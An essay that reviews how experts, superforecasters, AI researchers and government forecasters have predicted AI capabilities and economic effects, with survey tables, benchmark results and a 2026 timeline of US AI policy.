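The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became much more confident in the feedback loop in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and at least match the best experts in every field by 2030.

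Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by 2026 a model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI companies need this ability less than mathematicians do, because the companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why.

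The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works on one. But Patel also cites direct evidence. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will set off a huge acceleration within three years without more computing power. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date for it is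 2040.

Kokotajlo expects AI progress to keep accelerating, while Erdil thinks the evidence for this is still too weak. Their views are fairly close, because evidence four times as likely with an explosion as without one would raise Erdil's probability from 20% to 50%. They agree that even 20% is high enough to need a serious plan.

### Capability and the economy

A break in AI capability need not cause one in economic growth. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long delay between the two. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. The last stage depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working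 methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too.

METR's account of its measure supports part of this argument. An eight-hour horizon means that AI can often complete a well-specified task that would take a new hire eight hours. Most jobs involve background knowledge, working with other people, and goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. Patel partly agrees, saying in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is a mistake to expect them to automate all white-collar work.

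So far the economic record fits slow diffusion. Todd, who had underestimated AI's abilities, correctly predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. But slow diffusion doesn't rule out the feedback loop. AI research happens at a few companies that build the tools and can adopt them immediately, so that research could speed up while hospitals and law firms hardly change.

AI companies' revenue growth has accelerated. In Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The acceleration may come from Anthropic's rising share of the total rather than from a structural break, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold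 every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

Forecasters who predicted AI capabilities well may do worse once outcomes depend on politics and economics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that they succeeded largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic charts, a method that can't be used to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

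Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and AI agents. It also predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, neither of which happened as described. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario Kokotajlo helped write, has been roughly accurate on technical progress, but it wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

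The sample is small, and Kokotajlo worked on both scenarios. Nardo also doesn't compare these political predictions with anyone else's, so they may have failed because the questions were hard rather than because AI experts were unusually bad at them. Either way, a good record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone can predict how governments will respond to them.

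## How forecasters of AI have done

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest about threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

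The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
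| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both experts and superforecasters expected too little progress, and superforecasters expected less than experts did. If the four results were independent, they would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But better language models raise all four scores at once, so the evidence for trusting the experts is much weaker than that ratio suggests.

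The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors about AI. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually captured.

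Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well, so the result doesn't prove that extending trends works well for AI.

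The tournament can't show how fast participants adjusted, because all its forecasts date from 2022. It also gives little guidance about whose long-run views to trust, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various global catastrophes were.

Experts can also be out of date about what AI can already do. In a 2025 study of biological risk, most experts expected AI to match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030, but a model had done so by early 2025. Epoch AI cites the study as evidence that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help people with biology. The experts were wrong about what AI could do at roughly the time they were asked, so even a perfect estimate of its growth rate would not have corrected their forecasts.

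### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. One question is when unaided machines will have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

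| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in a single year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasters seem to have paid little attention for years and then corrected suddenly, though each survey had different respondents, which may explain some of the change.

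The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines outperforming humans at every task. A machine that can do every task better than humans should be able to do every job, so at least one of these dates can't represent what researchers believed. The occupations date was also 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

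The forecast dates also haven't always moved in one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting* describes a consistent shift towards earlier estimates, but it starts with an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose respondents gave about a 50% chance of human-level AI by the middle of the century. Researchers surveyed in 2016 put that date roughly a decade later.

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd's scoring of recent forecasts. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

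A forecaster whose median date is 2054 can still think 2026 is possible, so an error of 28 years makes the forecast look worse than it was. If the forecaster thinks a solution is equally likely in every year until it happens, a median 30 years away implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, and about 4% by September 2026. That is still a bad forecast, but no worse than the 2.3% chance superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal.

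People who followed AI more closely didn't do much better on this question. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Another panel of experts gave 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040, even though its question also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI.

### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The panel surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

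The panel keeps the same members from survey to survey, so researchers can measure how much individuals change their minds. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

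The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two rounds. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their estimates:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The average rose slightly, even though some people became less impressed. The change is clearer in the level each person considered most likely, which for superforecasters was most often "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

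Nobody can tell whether this was too slow until the right answer is known in 2040. If it turns out to be level 9, experts moved about 18% of the way there in nine months and superforecasters 26%. At those rates, halving the error would take experts about 32 months and superforecasters about 21, longer than the 15 months that Erceg and Levin estimated for beliefs about Volcker's policy. If the answer is level 8, the experts' average is already slightly too high.

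Some of the panel's short-term forecasts are easier to judge. In the same spring survey, members predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In under three weeks, the published record had risen by most of the amount that forecasters expected by the end of the year.

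Forecasts from an earlier round were less accurate. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the hard programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

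That result is less dramatic than it looks, because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. The institute also warned that later sets might be harder, although the 33% will still count for its forecasting question. The forecast for 2030 was evidently too low, but five problems are too few to show how much AI's programming ability had improved.

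#### A question about a question

The panel's most quoted early result was about the overall speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

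Yarrow Bouchard first noticed a mistake, and the blogger titotal followed up by showing that the experts had answered a different question. The survey had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress.

The two answers can differ a lot even for a careful forecaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, which is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%. A reader who took 30% as the forecaster's probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by half.

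It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its report and defended the design, arguing that the institute can score a forecast of the panel's verdict, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also said the mistake did not affect its main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report was still valid, but suggested also asking people directly for their own probabilities.

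Bouchard raised a second problem, which rewording the report can't fix. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who thought that unlikely had no slower scenario to choose, and seeing it called slow may have led them to raise their other forecasts. If so, the 23% could be too high as a measure of what experts believed.

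The comparison between summer 2025 and spring 2026 doesn't depend on this question, but the panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) still relies on its members' future judgement. In the spring 2026 survey, the institute defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and if so, expected it in 2050.

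### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Other forecasters did much better, particularly those who were making predictions only a year ahead. AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI helped to analyse the results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
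|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
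| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. For SWE-bench, the median forecast was seven points too high. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, which is good calibration. However, only about a third of respondents gave a usable interval, and each benchmark outcome tests the group only once, even if hundreds of people forecast it.

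These forecasters were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. That expectation doesn't explain their accuracy, though, because those who held it scored no better than the rest.

Respondents also had two advantages over the tournament's participants. They forecast one year ahead instead of up to three, and the survey listed the latest scores. Their worst numerical forecast was for revenue, where the listed figure was out of date. The survey listed a total of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion.

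Final revenue was 1.9 times the forecast, and two errors contributed about equally to the gap. Forecasters started from an outdated revenue figure, which accounts for a factor of about 1.36. They also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew 4.8-fold, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

Respondents also underestimated AI's biological risk, as the biosecurity experts had. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and it did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for models' ability to act independently. OpenAI raised both.

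#### Too low before o3, too high after it

OpenAI announced a much stronger reasoning model, o3, while the survey was still open. o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before the announcement put the end-of-2025 score below what o3 had already achieved in December 2024. After the announcement, the median forecast rose from about 30 points below the eventual result to about 10 points above it.

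This is the opposite of slow adjustment and resembles the overreaction that Bordalo and colleagues found in individual economic forecasters. Some of the excess may reflect differences in measurement. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI measured o3 at 19% at most and used its own, stricter results for the final score.

The survey's good calibration isn't typical of people who follow AI either. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of a personal website for 90% intervals on 30 questions. Carlini (2025) found the intervals so narrow that no possible answer to a question about programming contests fell within more than half of them. Overconfidence was similar among those who expected AGI soon and those who thought AI was a passing fad.

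#### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* how AI might progress month by month to superintelligence. Progress has mostly been slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary analysis. A year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

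AI 2027's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The leading company's value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, and Todd points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the leading company.

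Whether progress on METR's time horizon was slower or faster than predicted depends on which of two curves counts as the prediction. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the forecasters' published chart, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace implied by a central version of their model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work and chose how to combine the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a more flattering 75%, but they consider that figure less informative. They had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median was later, so progress somewhat slower than in their scenario is roughly what they expected.

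### Forecasters who changed their minds

In October 2026, Todd compared how several groups' AI forecasts had done over the previous 18 months. Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, AI experts were somewhat less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were better than most but often underestimated the speed of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

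Todd split the difference between the old trend and the new one, and also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as the same amount of progress. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

Scores are easy to misread this way. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem (the number solved for each one failed) double every quarter. A score that starts at 2% will rise to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and then 40%. Someone who sees the first rise of two points and expects two more each quarter will predict a final score of 12% instead of 40%.

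Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts faster, and more than once. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to new models, which had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon, and to METR's revised tasks, which had made the trend look steeper.

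In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the most aggressive version of their model had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance by November.

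All of them then moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

That might be the right response to an event they had thought so unlikely. It might also be an overreaction, because METR's report was the biggest reason for the change and outsiders can't check most of its key evidence. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which covers other companies too, is closer to the truth, the group will have to reverse part of the change.

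In spring 2026, a forecaster at Redwood Research made a less drastic update, nearly doubling the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. To justify that change, the new evidence has to be a little over twice as likely if automation is coming by then as if it isn't. Impressive results on large programming tasks could plausibly be that strong as evidence.

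Other forecasters have stated in advance how they would respond to evidence. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years of progress into two. Superforecasters gave 8%, but raised this to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If AI does that, researchers can check whether these forecasters revise their views by as much as they said they would.

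### Slow learning, exponentials or selection?

Some of the evidence that people underestimate AI is weaker than it looks, because a forecast date that is too late can be proven wrong much sooner than one that is too early. Suppose forecasters give 20 milestones a median date ten years away, each milestone has the same chance of arriving in any year until it does, and these probabilities are correct. After four years, about five milestones will have arrived, all at least six years before their median date. None of the other 15 can be late yet. Anyone who scored only the five would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had expected progress to be much too slow.

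This affects the mathematics problem that researchers expected to be solved around 2054, the virology test expected after 2030 and the programming score expected in 2030. The solution of a Millennium problem in 2026 is still strong evidence against the researchers' forecast, which implied that a solution so early was unlikely. But the 28-year gap shouldn't be treated as a typical error.

The AI Digest survey is less vulnerable to this problem because all its questions had the same deadline. Of its seven numerical forecasts, three were clearly too low, two were too high and two were nearly perfect. Almost every prediction in AI 2027 also had a date, and the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. These forecasters were unusually enthusiastic about AI, however. Their results show that underestimation wasn't inevitable, but the tournament's participants still underestimated all three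 benchmark scores.

People who write forecasting questions also tend to choose tests that current models fail but better ones might pass. AI companies then train their models on similar tasks. Progress on such tests may be faster than progress in general, so forecasters who thought about AI's abilities in general would have predicted too little progress on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because SWE-bench was one of the companies' favourite tests and progress on it was slower than both AI Digest's respondents and Kokotajlo's group predicted.

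Misreading exponential growth is harder to separate from slow learning, because both make forecasts too low. The panel's forecasts of the 80% time horizon allow a rough check. The table starts from the record of 1.5 hours on April 20 and projects it to the end of 2026, using METR's doubling times for different periods. METR calculated those doubling times for tasks that models complete half of the time, so the table assumes the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

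| Models used to estimate the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours are both slightly below what the oldest and slowest trend implies. Both groups expected the horizon to more than double in about eight months, so they were accounting for exponential growth. They seem to have used an outdated growth rate, although METR had published the faster rates in January.

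The fastest trend, based only on models released since 2024, may also have been too fast. Todd had predicted six hours, and thought in October that this was on track. If six hours proves correct, a forecast based entirely on that trend will have been too high by a factor of 1.8, and the median expert's forecast too low by the same factor. A forecast midway between the two would then have worked well.

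If the break came in April 2024, the best estimate in Epoch AI's analysis, Todd adopted the faster trend about 20 months later, around when good statistical evidence for it first appeared. Two years after the break, the panel's median expert was still forecasting in line with the old rate. These lags are rough estimates, because the date of the break is uncertain by more than a year and Todd is one person reporting on past mistakes.

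The same experts also seem to have expected growth to slow soon. At the rate implied by their forecast for the end of 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028. Medians of two separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, and the experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power. But the pattern is much like that of the solar projections, which started from each new level and then showed growth leveling off.

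## How governments and central banks have judged AI

Governments set taxes, spending and interest rates partly on official growth forecasts, so their forecasters have to estimate how much AI will add to growth. Forecasters in the United States and Britain have so far assumed that the gains will be small or will come mostly after the forecast period ends.

### What official forecasters assume

In December 2024 the CBO published its first report on AI, which the House Budget Committee (2024) had commissioned. In a qualitative analysis, CBO (2024) concluded that AI could raise or lower federal revenue and spending, and that the size and timing of the effects were uncertain.

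In January 2026, CBO (2026) predicted that US output would grow by 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028, and listed the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth. A month later, CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projected the same average rate through 2036. According to the think tank AEI, AI accounts for 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth in that forecast. If that is an annual figure, AI would make output about 1% higher after ten years.

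The CBO's growth forecast for the years after 2026 was about the same as in January 2025, but CBO (2026) says that some changes raised the forecast while others lowered it. Slower workforce growth, for example, may have offset a more optimistic view of AI, so the similar forecast doesn't prove that the CBO had ignored a year of AI progress.

The Trump administration expected growth of 3.0% a year. After ten years, an economy growing at that rate would be 12% larger than one growing at 1.8%. Lawder and Cowan report that officials had projected 3–4% for 2026 alone, pointing to investment in factories and AI data centres. A high forecast was also useful to these officials because, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026), the expected productivity boost from AI was central to the administration's demands for lower interest rates.

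In Britain, the OBR estimated in November 2025 that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) adds that the OBR considered the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of that decade. The OBR's trend forecast ran only to 2030, so it would have included little of this gain even if the OBR had been sure of it. In March 2026, the OBR described its new forecast as little changed.

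The British figure of 0.8 points is the top of a range, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figure of 0.1 points, which is part of a central forecast.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, but they found only small effects by mid-2026. They attribute most of the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that came before generative AI. Their staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, doesn't represent the Federal Reserve's views.

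### The 1990s as a precedent

Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, argued that an AI productivity boom would let the Fed cut interest rates. Alan Greenspan set a precedent in 1996, when he resisted raising rates because he was early to believe in that decade's productivity revival.

Greenspan was right about productivity, but that is a weak argument for low interest rates. His Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between mid-1999 and May 2000, when the productivity boom was well under way. A boom can push rates up because companies borrow to invest, and shareholders spend some of their gains, before the extra output arrives.

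AI seems to have raised demand first. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that six large AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and that higher costs were reaching the prices of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues found price effects large enough to raise headline inflation. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, was optimistic about AI's long-run effect on productivity but warned that AI's demand for capital was raising financing costs for other industries (Brainard 2025).

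American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* reports that leading academics rejected Warsh's argument in a Financial Times poll. Someone can therefore believe in an AI productivity boom and still oppose rate cuts, so a central bank's interest rate decisions are poor evidence of what it believes about AI.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would affect the US economy (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

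The median respondent in every group surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. The paper compares this growth rate with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

The gap between 2.5% and the CBO's 1.8% is seven times the CBO's allowance for AI. But respondents may also have disagreed with the CBO about immigration or taxes, or may have extrapolated from recent growth. The US economy grew faster than 2.5% in both 2023 and 2024, and the public gave the same median as the experts, which is a slight reason to suspect extrapolation.

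Economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Their forecasts of workforce participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, show how little they thought they knew about its consequences. The rate was 62.6% in 2025, and InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives these forecasts for 2050:

| AI progress | Median forecast | 10th to 90th percentile |
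|---|---|---|
| Slow | 59.2% | |
| Moderate | 57.0% | |
| Rapid | 55.0% | 45.5% to 61.0% |

The medians for slow and rapid progress are 4.2 points apart, but the range for rapid progress alone covers 15.5 points. Karger and colleagues likewise find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. Even with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities, an official could be very unsure what to put in the budget.

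### Has official caution been correct?

So far the data on output and jobs support the cautious forecasts. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman put the extra spending into the model Federal Reserve staff use to forecast the US economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend. About 1 point of that paid for imported equipment, which doesn't count towards US GDP, leaving roughly 0.3 points of domestic production.

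The stock market boom that accompanied the construction had an equally large effect. Together, the construction and the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points in total since mid-2024. They therefore added only about 0.3 points to GDP growth in each of the two years.

Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gained from using AI or from the new data centres. He sees signs of gains from AI use but calls them "debatable and not large". The simulation also assumes that people base their expectations of growth on patterns in past data, not on what AI can do, so it can't show what would happen if companies and households started acting on a forecast of transformative AI.

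Carollo and colleagues found that AI had small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of change for early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, as one would expect if the technology spreads slowly.

Others think the productivity gains have begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had started to benefit from earlier investment in AI. In this view, productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while companies reorganise their work and then rising. One good year is weak evidence for this, and Carollo and colleagues trace most of the pickup to earlier causes.

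But two years of small effects don't show that official forecasts for the 2030s are right. Suppose AI raised trend productivity growth by half a point in January 2026. A forecaster using the gain of 0.115 that roughly fits past American forecasts would raise their estimate of trend growth by only about 0.15 points after three years of data. If AI's effects instead arrive mainly after 2030, as the OBR expects, today's figures contain almost no evidence about their size.

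### From belief to decision in Washington

Decisions about dangerous AI models followed a different timetable from the economic forecasts. In 2026 the US government acted within days in one case, but by December it had still not passed a law.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order that calls for a voluntary review of new AI models |
| June 4 | Two House members release a bipartisan draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years |
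| June 12 | The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models |
| July 1 | Both models return |
| August 1 | Deadline for agencies to design the voluntary review |
| September 29 | Six AI companies sign a safety accord with the White House |
| October 13 | The government has still not published the review framework |
| December 3 | The White House and the companies set the accord's first deadlines |
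| December 4 | Three bills on the most advanced AI models are on the table in Congress |

Failure to notice AI's progress does not fully explain the delay before June. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble tasks in an order President Biden signed in October 2023. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and more than 16 months passed before a similar one replaced it. A federal standards agency also already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before release.

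Under the June order, the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence.

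Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both. The day after the action, Hendrix (2026) concluded in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Washington lacked a plan for such cases. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement that resulted a de facto licensing system.

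The government acted before experts agreed. That spring, the median expert on the LEAP panel still expected AGI around 2050, and METR didn't publish its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic until October. The CRS describes the model as having advanced cyber capabilities, and officials can respond to a specific danger like that without a view on when AGI will arrive.

Acting early can also mean acting on a false alarm. The models returned after 19 days, which could mean that the ban was unnecessary or that Anthropic and the government had fixed a real problem. The public record doesn't show which.

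Companies were slow to see the policy change coming. Many had counted on the administration's hands-off approach, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes the industry as reeling by late June.

#### Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

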